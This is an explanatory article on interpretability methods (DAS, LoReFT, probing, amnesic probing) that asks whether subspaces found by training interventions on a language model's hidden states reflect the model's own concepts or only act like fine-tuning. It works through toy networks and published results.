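# Whether subspaces learned by training interventions correspond to a model's own concepts

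## How interventions on hidden states are trained and scored

A language model such as Llama or GPT-2 turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the intermediate numbers represent. One of its main techniques is to change some of these numbers partway through the computation and observe how the output changes.

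Some methods use gradient descent to find which part of a hidden state to change. Researchers choose a target output, train a small edit until the model produces it, and then interpret the edited part as where the model represents a concept, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Critics argue that this training can itself create the behaviour that researchers attribute to the model, much as ordinary fine-tuning would.

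### Hidden states, directions and subspaces

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Each layer then computes a new vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors. The vector at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*, written h. All hidden states in a model have the same length, d. Llama-2 7B, for example, has 32 layers and d = 4,096. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities.

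Geometrically, h is a point in a space with d axes, one for each number in the list. Researchers often call each of these numbers a neuron. A *direction* is a unit vector p in this space, and it need not lie along any axis. The dot product p·h measures how far h extends along p. A set of k directions at right angles to one another spans a k-dimensional *subspace*. If these directions are the columns of a d × k matrix P, then Pᵀh lists the k coordinates of h inside the subspace.

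Single neurons tend to take part in representing several concepts, as *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out, so a concept may have no neuron of its own. Researchers therefore look at directions that combine several neurons. Their working assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*, that models encode concepts as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by writing the hidden state as a sum, h = c₁ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. Much of the early support for the hypothesis came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

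Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of the linear representation hypothesis, and one can be true without the others. In the subspace version, differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" all lie along one line. In the measurement version, a linear function of the hidden state h gives the odds that the output will be in French. In the intervention version, adding a vector to h switches the output from English to French and changes nothing else. Park and colleagues proved that the three agree under a suitable choice of inner product, but their proof covers only the last layer, and most of the interventions in this debate act on earlier layers.

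The evidence that models represent concepts linearly is mixed, and it depends on how a researcher frames the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers recovered whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they classified the piece as the current player's or the opponent's. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept is a single direction, has counterexamples. For instance, days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset.

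### Copying part of one run into another

Researchers test whether a hidden state matters for a concept by copying it from the model's run on a *source input* into its run on a *base input*. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark built from pairs of grammatical sentences. In one pair, the base input is "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and the source input is "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are".

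The researcher first runs the model on the source input and saves the hidden state h_s at one site, say layer 10 at the token "authors". The researcher then runs the model on the base input, replaces the hidden state h_b at layer 10 of the token "author" with h_s, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the prediction changes from "is" to "are", the saved state encoded the noun's grammatical number and later layers used it.

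This *interchange intervention* is called *whole-state patching* because it copies the entire hidden state. It involves no training. Many papers call the same operation "activation patching", although *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), notes that this term also covers edits that set activations to zero or add noise. Taking values from a real run is attractive because the model could have produced them.

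Whole-state patching can locate information, but it cannot separate one concept from another at the same site. This hardly matters for "author" and "authors", where the two sentences differ in nothing else, but it matters a good deal for the facts about cities that Huang and colleagues study. If the state for Tokyo in the source input "Tokyo is a large city" is copied into the base input "Paris is in the continent of", the answer may well change from "Europe" to "Asia". But the same patch may also change the answer to "People in Paris speak" to "Japanese", because the patch copies everything the state encodes about Tokyo. A claim to have found the model's representation of *continent* therefore needs an edit that changes the first answer but not the second.

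The remedy is to copy only a subspace:

h_new = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The intervention computes h_new = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), which adds to the base state h_b only the part of the difference h_s − h_b that lies inside the subspace. The columns of P are orthonormal (unit length and mutually perpendicular), so PᵀP is the identity matrix and Pᵀh_new = Pᵀh_s. The edited state therefore has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and keeps its base values in every direction perpendicular to it. If the subspace has as many dimensions as the hidden state (k = d), the formula reduces to whole-state patching. If k = 1, it becomes h_b + (p·h_s − p·h_b)p, which shifts the state along a single line.

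Huang and colleagues score an edit by averaging how often it changes the attribute it should change and how often it leaves other attributes intact. On Llama-2 7B, with entities absent from the training data, patching the whole hidden state scored 40.5%, while patching only a trained subspace scored 56.5%.

### Directions from probes, averages and dictionaries

The formula works with any P, so Arora and colleagues apply it to directions from several methods and compare the effects. Three of the alternatives to training on the model's output come up often in the debate.

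A *probe* is a classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from hidden states. For a property with two values, a linear probe computes a·h + c, and the weight vector a can serve as the direction. The probe learns only from hidden states and labels, so high accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

The *difference of means* requires no optimisation. It is the mean hidden state of, say, all singular examples minus the mean of all plural ones, μ₁ − μ₂.

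A *dictionary feature* comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as h ≈ b₀ + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, with a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients xᵢ at zero. Each vector Wᵢ is one feature. There are usually more features than dimensions (Huang and colleagues trained 16,384 for hidden states of 4,096 numbers). Training uses no concept labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

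All of these are lists of d numbers, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they should not be treated as rival estimates of one thing. A difference of means is a displacement added to a hidden state, whereas a probe is applied to a hidden state to measure it. If we re-express every hidden state h as Ah for an invertible matrix A, the displacement v becomes Av, but the probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings.

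*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates a related gap with vectors for "cat" and "happy" that are not at right angles. For example, if "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), a probe that responds to "cat" and ignores "happy" has to be perpendicular to the "happy" vector. The probe (1, −0.75) meets this condition, giving a reading of 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", but it points almost 37 degrees away from the "cat" vector. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore differ from the best direction for writing it.

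### Training the subspace with DAS

Distributed alignment search (DAS) selects the subspace by how editing it changes the model's output. Earlier work searched through groups of neurons by brute force and assumed that each concept had a separate group. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to replace both practices.

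The researcher begins with a *causal model*, a small program whose named intermediate variables might correspond to what the network computes. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use the schoolbook method, with a variable for the carried 1.

That program then supplies the training labels. Suppose the base input is "17+25" and the source input is "30+47". The units add up to 12 in the base, so the carry is 1, and to 7 in the source, so the carry is 0. Running the program on 17+25 with the carry forced to 0 gives 32, which becomes the *counterfactual label* for this pair. The original sums are 42 and 77, so an edit that simply copied the source's answer would fail.

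Next the researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, and starts P at random. For every pair in the training set the model processes both inputs, with the subspace swap applied to the base run, and the loss is the cross-entropy against the counterfactual label y:

L(P) = − Σ log p(y | base input, with h_b replaced by h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b))

Gradient descent lowers this sum. The gradients pass back through the later layers, but training updates only P and leaves the model's weights frozen. In the original version, Geiger and colleagues learned a full d × d rotation and swapped the first few rotated coordinates. Huang and colleagues save computation by learning only the k vectors they need. The function that re-expresses h so that different coordinates stand for different variables is called an *alignment map*. In DAS it is linear. Geiger and colleagues required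 it to be a rotation, while Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, allow any invertible matrix.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs on which the edited model's output equals the causal model's output) / (all pairs tested)

Several details affect how to interpret an IIA score. Grant and colleagues compute IIA on new pairs, which is safer. The main tables in the original DAS paper report IIA on the training pairs and keep the best of three random starts, so those early scores tend to be high. Mueller and colleagues drop every pair on which the unedited model gets an answer wrong, because a causal model of correct addition doesn't describe failed addition. When a task has only two equally common outputs, guessing gives an IIA of 50%.

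Scores vary widely. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, compared with 60% for the best brute-force search over groups of neurons. Mueller and colleagues tested for the one that is carried when adding numbers, and got 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 35% at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B.

For tasks with two candidate words, Arora and colleagues prefer a graded measure, the log odds-ratio. It multiplies the odds of the base answer before the edit by the odds of the source answer after it, and takes the logarithm. If the odds of "is" over "are" were 4 to 1 before the edit and 1 to 4 afterwards, the value is log 16, about 2.8. An edit without effect scores 0. Unlike IIA, the log odds-ratio keeps rising as the odds shift further after the answer has flipped, so stronger edits score higher. Arora and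 colleagues trained on 400 pairs per task and tested on 100 others.

### A network with two neurons

Geiger and colleagues explain the point of DAS with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to output "true" only if both are true. Its hidden state has two numbers:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its neurons, h₁ and h₂, mixes both inputs. The output is "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The causal model has one variable for each input, and the task is to find the variable for the first input in the hidden state.

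The base input (0, 1) has hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) has hidden state (0.60, 1.28). Setting the first variable to its source value makes both inputs true, so the causal model outputs "true". Copying only the neuron h₁ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54. The network then outputs "false", so the edit fails.

The intervention can instead copy the coordinate along the direction p = (0.94, 0.34). This coordinate is 0 in the base state and 1 in the source state. The edited state is (−0.34, 0.94) + 1 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). Its entries sum to 1.88, and the output is "true", as predicted.

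Whole-state patching would have passed this test as well. It fails when the source input is (1, 0), because it brings the false second input along with the true first one. Running through all sixteen combinations of base and source input gives these scores:

| Part of the source state that the edit copies | Pairs that match the causal model | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 12 of 16 | 75% |
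| Neuron h₁ | 15 of 16 | 94% |
| Direction (0.94, 0.34) | 16 of 16 | 100% |

Even a neuron that mixes the two inputs scores 94%, and a perfect score does not determine the exact direction. The correct angle is 20 degrees, but every direction between roughly 14 and 23 degrees also gets all sixteen pairs right, because the output depends only on whether the sum clears the threshold.

### From DAS to LoReFT

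A year after DAS, *ReFT* (2024) turned the same operation into a way of adapting models to new tasks. Write R for the transpose of P, so that R has r orthonormal rows of length d, where r is the number of dimensions (k above). The interchange intervention is then h_b + Rᵀ(Rh_s − Rh_b). The new method, low-rank linear subspace representation fine-tuning or LoReFT, edits a hidden state h as follows:

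Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

As before, R defines the subspace. W is an r × d matrix, and b is a bias vector of length r that does not depend on the base input. Training fits R, W and b together while the model's weights stay frozen.

The two formulas differ in only one term. Where the interchange intervention has Rh_s, the coordinates from the source run, LoReFT has Wh + b. Since RRᵀ is the identity, multiplying the edited state by R gives RΦ(h) = Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b. The edit therefore replaces the old coordinates in the subspace with a learned function of the current hidden state and leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. *ReFT* aptly calls Wh + b a "learned projected source", although it doesn't come from a source input. LoReFT also uses no causal model, and its labels are the correct answers to whatever task one wants the model to perform.

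The two-neuron network shows how much freedom this adds. If R stays at the direction (0.94, 0.34), which carries the first input, and W = (1.20, 2.56) and b = 0, the edit writes the value 2x₁ + 2x₂ in place of the first input. The sum h₁ + h₂ becomes 2.56 for the input (1, 0) and 3.16 for (0, 1), and stays at 0 for (0, 0). The network then outputs "true" if *either* input is true, although its weights haven't changed. An interchange intervention on that direction could write only 0 or 1, the values that real inputs produce there.

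On full-size models, the method works well for fine-tuning with few trained parameters. Across eight commonsense benchmarks, LoReFT brought LLaMA-7B to an average accuracy of 80.2% with trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total. LoRA, a standard method that learns small updates to the weights, reached 74.7% with 0.826%. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) borrow LoReFT's practice of editing only prompt tokens and train vectors that make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers.

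DAS began as a tool for explaining models, and LoReFT uses the same central operation to change them. DAS has to write values taken from a real run and match a causal model's predictions across many pairs, while LoReFT can write whatever lowers the loss. But both choose a subspace by whether editing it yields the desired output. *ReFT* acknowledges that the method's power may come from creating new causal pathways in the model or changing the strength of existing ones. If a trained edit can succeed in that way, its success leaves open whether the model was already using the subspace for the concept or whether a well-chosen edit there is only enough to produce the answer.

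## What it takes for a subspace to be the model's own concept

The claim that a model represents X in a subspace, where X might be a noun's grammatical number, bundles together five properties:

- *Decodability*: a probe can recover the value of X from the hidden state's coordinates in the subspace.
- *Control*: editing those coordinates changes the output as a change in X would.
- *Use*: when nobody edits anything, the model's own computation passes X through the subspace on the way to the output.
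- *Selectivity*: the edit leaves other properties of the input as they were.
- *Generalisation*: the result holds on inputs that played no part in finding the subspace.

DAS trains for control. Its score, IIA, measures control and, with new pairs and well-chosen labels, some generalisation and selectivity. It doesn't measure use.

### A network with four neurons

A toy network shows how a subspace can have some of the properties without the others. The network completes openings such as "Yesterday the authors" with "is", "are", "was" or "were", and its hidden state has four neurons. Neuron 1 is 1 for a plural noun and 0 for a singular one. Neuron 2 is 1 for the past tense and 0 for the present. Neuron 3 always equals neuron 1 but has no effect on the output, and neuron 4 is always 0. The verb is plural if neurons 1 and 4 add up to more than 0.6, and past tense if neuron 2 exceeds 0.6.

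Neuron 1 has all five properties. Neuron 3 is decodable but unused, because a probe on it always gets the noun's number right, but changing the neuron never changes the verb.

Writing 1 into neuron 4 makes the verb plural and writing −1 makes it singular, whatever the noun. Neither changes the tense. On ordinary inputs, though, the neuron is 0 and contributes nothing. Researchers call such a direction dormant. An interchange intervention on neuron 4 alone would fail because it would copy a 0 over a 0, but an edit that writes its own values, as LoReFT's does, would succeed on every input.

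Selectivity fails if the edit copies neurons 1 and 2 together. With "Today the author" as the base and "Yesterday the authors" as the source, the verb becomes "were" instead of "are".

To see how a subspace can fail to generalise, suppose that every plural training sentence is in the past tense, every singular one is in the present, and the researcher scores only the verb's number. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) then gets a perfect score, since swapping its coordinate moves neurons 1 and 2 by a full unit each. But if the base is "Today the author" and the source is "Today the authors", the swap moves neuron 1 only to 0.5 and the verb stays singular.

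| Part of the hidden state | Decodability | Control | Use | Selectivity | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neuron 3 | yes | no | no | – | – |
| Neuron 4, with written values | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Neurons 1 and 2 together | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | in training set | in training set | partly | no | no |

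### Amnesic probing

Real models also carry information they don't seem to need. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) looked for such information in BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's hidden states, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

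Deleting directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after deleting the property | Words correct after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
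| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but deleting the phrase-boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points. The dependency result is much weaker than it looks, because the method had to delete 738 directions, nearly the whole hidden state, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

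The phrase-boundary result also has limits. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by this one. And when they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. So whether a model uses information can depend on the layer and the kind of input. Still, the result shows that a model doesn't necessarily need information at a layer just because a probe can read it there.

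### From a successful edit to a concept

The inference from a successful trained intervention to a concept has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Editing the subspace yields the output that the causal model predicts for a change in X.
2. Only a subspace that carries X would yield that output.
3. The model uses this subspace on ordinary inputs.
4. Therefore the subspace is the model's representation of X.

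A high IIA supports premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 need evidence of their own.

Objections to premise 1 concern the test set. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that DAS may find a variable that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used in the search, and that this danger grows as search methods become more powerful. Poor selectivity is also a problem for premise 1, because an edit that changes both number and tense hasn't produced the effect of changing number alone. Better test pairs can settle both doubts.

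One objection to premise 2 is that a trained edit can itself create the desired output, as fine-tuning would. Another comes from theorems showing that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can fit any algorithm to almost any network.

Rival explanations can pass the test even when the candidates are enumerated rather than learned by gradient descent. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then enumerated the groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate variables of two different algorithms. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, each with several different groups of neurons. XOR has only four possible inputs, which limits how well the test can distinguish the candidates, and a richer task might exclude more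 of them. Still, the finding suggests that a subspace that passes may be only one of several that would.

According to the dormant-pathway objection to premise 3, an edit can work through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. One check is to remove the subspace and see whether normal behaviour gets worse. This check can miss a subspace that the model normally uses, because later layers may contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss.

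### Harding's criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what makes an internal state a representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted conditions into tests for language models:

- *Information*: the hidden states carry information about X. A probe that predicts X accurately on unseen inputs establishes this.
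- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: a hidden state could, at least in principle, get X wrong.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

Testing whether a model uses a property X requires an edit a that turns the hidden state h into a(h). The edit must make probes for X less certain, so that H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), where H is entropy and g is any accurate probe that could plausibly stand in for the way later layers extract X. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The model uses X if such an edit makes the output worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If it uses the subject's number, removing that information should push the two towards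 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" might also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model uses number.

This test combines use with selectivity. Misrepresentation adds an explanation of errors, which none of the five properties covers. Harding imagines that BERT, trained to judge grammar, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". If it does so because its hidden state represents "waltzes" as a verb, then an edit that makes probes classify the word as a noun, and changes nothing else, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

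Amnesic probing only approximates the test for use. A non-linear probe can still recover some of the deleted information, so the model may still be using it even if accuracy doesn't drop. Deletion can also destroy other properties that share the same directions, and a drop in accuracy may come from losing those instead.

Harding also points out that interchange interventions assume the model represented X correctly when it processed the source input. Otherwise, copying the hidden state doesn't set X to the source's value, and nothing about the input guarantees that the assumption holds. Mueller and colleagues drop pairs that the unedited model gets wrong, which makes the assumption more likely to hold but doesn't prove it.

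In the four-neuron network, neuron 4 fails the information criterion because it never varies. The criteria help less in choosing between neurons 1 and 3 because they apply to the hidden state as a whole. An edit that makes every probe for number less certain has to change both neurons. That edit would make the network worse at choosing the right verb, which would show that the hidden state represents number without showing which of the two neurons matters.

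*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these criteria are less general because they tie representation to a particular task. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a narrow domain. Tying representation to a task seems appropriate for learned subspaces, since researchers find each one using a particular dataset and set of target outputs.

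### What counts as changing the concept

To test for control, we have to decide which edits count as changing X. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to show how this decision can make a test impossible to fail. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar sets B to 5, but A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again. Eventually he finds an action that does not change A, and Sofia declares her model confirmed. No result could have counted against her model, because she accepts an action as an intervention on B only when the outcome matches her prediction.

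Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under Sofia's policy, every causal model that fits the passive observations passes every test by intervention. They also prove that four reasonable rules lead to the same policy when combined:

- An action that has exactly the effects of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions are under study.
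- An action that creates new dependencies between variables does not count.

A test that can fail must drop at least one of these rules, for instance by accepting only the simplest action that sets B to 5.

Training a subspace resembles Omar's search, because gradient descent moves away from edits whose outputs disagree with the causal model until it finds one that agrees. Success on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence. On new pairs, the subspace is already fixed and the edit can fail, so success there is non-circular evidence, at least that the subspace controls the model's output.

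Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an unusually favourable case, because a network's wiring is itself a causal model and it is clear what setting a neuron means. It is less clear what setting a concept means when the concept is made up of several parts. In their simplified medical example, a heart disease score rises by 2 for each unit of one type of cholesterol and falls by 1 for each unit of another, so "raise total cholesterol by one unit" has no single effect. "Make the noun plural" is also ambiguous in the four-neuron network. A researcher can write 1 into neuron 1 or neuron 4, and the resulting verb doesn't reveal which one the network uses for number.

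### The weaker reading

On a weaker reading, a learned subspace describes only what interventions can do. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as a minimal sense in which a network implements an algorithm. The causal model is then a "map" of control that a researcher can use to predict which edit will produce which output. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position, in which an explanation must support prediction or manipulation but needn't be unique.

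Geiger, Harding and Icard add that such a map may explain very little. They expect an algorithm to predict new behaviour only if its variables correspond to parts "native to how the system works". Researchers usually want such predictions, either for inputs they haven't tried or for the system after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, but not whether two arrows match, despite being able to tell up from down. Whatever internal state the child used to judge shapes and faces didn't represent sameness in general. Likewise, a subspace that works only on the kind of input used to find it doesn't represent the general concept.

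What people can do with a subspace depends on which reading is right. Someone who only wants plural verbs can edit neuron 4 as effectively as neuron 1. But someone monitoring the network would learn nothing from neuron 4, because it stays at 0 whatever the noun is. Neuron 1, not neuron 4, also helps explain why the network wrote "are" after "Today the authors".

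## The argument that trained interventions are fine-tuning

When a researcher fine-tunes a model to answer in German, the weight update contains directions that produce German. Few people would conclude that the original model kept its concept of German in those directions, because the training put them there. According to the fine-tuning objection, the subspaces that LoReFT learns are no different:

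1. The directions in which fine-tuning changes a model are not, without further evidence, directions that the model already used for a concept.
2. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning.
3. Therefore the subspace that LoReFT learns is not, without further evidence, one that the model already used for a concept.

Premise 2 is largely a matter of algebra, but defenders of trained interventions can dispute premise 1 by arguing that a very small edit to a frozen model has to rely on what the model already contains. They can also argue that DAS differs enough from LoReFT that the argument doesn't apply to it.

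### LoReFT as a weight update

Collecting the terms that multiply h turns the LoReFT edit into a linear map plus a constant:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) = (I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb

The d × d matrix Rᵀ(W − R) has rank at most r, because it compresses h to r numbers before expanding them back to d. LoReFT changes each hidden state h by adding a fixed vector and a linear function of h with rank at most r.

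Suppose that h is the output of a single weight matrix V, so that h = Vx, and that the edit acts at every token position. Then:

Φ(Vx) = (V + Rᵀ(W − R)V)x + Rᵀb

A network with the weights V + Rᵀ(W − R)V, an extra bias Rᵀb and no intervention gives the same outputs as the original network with the intervention. LoRA trains this kind of weight update. It replaces V with V + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. Here, B = Rᵀ and A = (W − R)V.

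The two-neuron network shows the folding in numbers. Its hidden layer is a single matrix, and folding in the LoReFT edit that turned "both inputs" into "either input" gives

h₁ = 1.88x₁ + 1.54x₂ and h₂ = 0.68x₁ + 1.62x₂

These weights give the same sum h₁ + h₂ as the intervention for every input. Describing the original weights as frozen does not change what the network computes.

In a language model, the usual LoReFT edit can't be folded into a weight matrix in this way. It acts on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. *ReFT* calls this stream "weightless". No single matrix produces the sum, which contains the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Multiplying each term by I + Rᵀ(W − R) would produce the right total, but it would also change the inputs to the earlier layers, which read from the same stream.

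*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) proves that weight updates and activation edits can express different functions. In its example, a layer outputs (x + F(x), 0), where x arrives unchanged from the previous layer and F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. When x = −1, the output is (−1, 0). Changing the weights that multiply F(x) has no effect here because F(x) is 0, but editing the sum can double the −1 or copy it into the second coordinate. A weight update can strengthen F(x) without changing x, which the edit can't do because it acts only on their sum.

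The other obstacle is that LoReFT edits the hidden states of only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, whereas a weight matrix multiplies the hidden state of every token. *ReFT* gives this as the main reason its approach is not a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, since the standard framework for those methods has no notion of position. It classifies a rival representation-editing method as an adapter, partly because that method edits every token.

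These differences distinguish LoReFT from LoRA, but they give little reason to think that the learned subspace corresponds to one of the model's own concepts. An edit to the residual stream is still a small trained layer inserted into a frozen network. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly groups ReFT with adapters and trained prefixes, as methods that first extend the network. The number of tokens an edit changes also has no bearing on whether its directions already represented anything in the model.

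Trained edits and fine-tuning also have similar effects in practice. Adila and colleagues show that small edits to hidden states and small changes to weights have nearly the same first-order effect on a layer. Their residual-stream edits trained 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and came, on average, within 0.2 to 0.9% of its accuracy.

Ordinary fine-tuning also makes low-rank changes to hidden states, so an edit's low rank is not evidence that it has found a concept. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measured how fine-tuning on three tasks shifted a model's hidden states. A single direction accounted for 68 to 79% of the variance in the shift at layer 7 and 17 to 33% at layer 22. Fine-tuning also changed dictionary features not directly connected to the task, which is good evidence for premise 1.

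### What the learned matrices can mean

For d = 4,096 and r = 4, the matrices R and W have 16,384 entries each and b has 4, which makes 32,772 trained numbers. Some of them are redundant, because different values of R, W and b can produce the same edit.

Let Q be any r × r orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ = I. Replace R, W and b with QR, QW and Qb. The rows of QR are still orthonormal, since QR(QR)ᵀ = QRRᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ = I, and the new edit is

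h + (QR)ᵀ(QWh + Qb − QRh) = h + RᵀQᵀQ(Wh + b − Rh) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The new edit equals the old one for every h, so the model's outputs and the training loss are also identical. The data therefore provide no basis for choosing one version over another.

In the four-neuron network, suppose the two rows of R pick out neuron 1, which carries the noun's number, and neuron 2, which carries the tense. A researcher might name the rows "number" and "tense". Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), which mix number and tense. Rotating W and b to match leaves the edit unchanged. So when r is 2 or more, the individual rows of R have no meaning, though their span might.

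Even the span may be partly arbitrary. If W = R and b = 0, the edit leaves every hidden state unchanged, whatever R is. More generally, the edit determines the span only if W − R and b together use all r dimensions.

The span of R also describes only where the edit writes, while the rows of W − R determine what it reads. In the two-neuron example, the edit writes along (0.94, 0.34) but reads along (0.26, 2.22), more than 60 degrees away. If a LoReFT edit does respond to a concept in the hidden state, that concept may lie largely outside the subspace that R defines.

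The same kind of redundancy exists in LoRA, where, as Li and colleagues note, any invertible r × r matrix can pass between A and B without changing the update. Subtracting the redundant dimensions and the constraints on R gives the number of independent ways in which each edit can vary:

| Trained object, d = 4,096 and rank 4 | Trained numbers | Independent dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 16,384 | 16,368 |
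| LoRA update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 32,768 | 32,752 |
| LoReFT edit at one site | 32,772 | 32,756 |

LoReFT has four more dimensions than LoRA, which are the four entries of b. DAS has half as many because it learns only which subspace to write to, not the values to write there.

### The comparison with DiReFT

If LoReFT worked because concepts occupy subspaces, one might expect it to suffer when the subspace structure goes. *ReFT* tested a variant without that structure, called DiReFT:

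Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

Here W₁ and W₂ are unconstrained r × d matrices, and the edit no longer subtracts the old coordinates. LoReFT did slightly better than DiReFT. Its average accuracy on the eight commonsense benchmarks was 1.2 points higher with both LLaMA-7B and Llama-3 8B. In instruction following with Llama-2 7B, LoReFT's outputs won 85.6% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, and DiReFT's won 84.9%.

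However, LoReFT and DiReFT can express exactly the same edits. Any W₂ can be written as W₂ᵀ = RᵀC, where R has orthonormal rows and C is an r × r matrix. Setting W = R + CW₁ and using Cb as the bias then turns the DiReFT edit into a LoReFT edit. Conversely, setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R turns any LoReFT edit into a DiReFT edit. The gap in scores must therefore come from training, including the choice of settings such as the learning rate.

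Further variants support this. *ReFT* removed parts of the formula one at a time and averaged accuracy over four arithmetic datasets:

| Edit | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| No subtraction: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9% | 49.3% |
| No orthonormal rows: h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) | 42.4% | 49.0% |
| DiReFT, with neither | 40.6% | 48.0% |
| Constant overwrite: h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1% | 47.4% |
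| Constant addition: h + Rᵀb | 31.3% | 39.5% |

The first four rows describe the same set of possible edits. Dropping either feature alone changed the average by at most 0.6 points, which is within the spread between runs. DiReFT scored lower, but it was also the only variant with its own training settings. The variants in the last two rows are less expressive because the values they write no longer depend on h, and they scored lower on both models.

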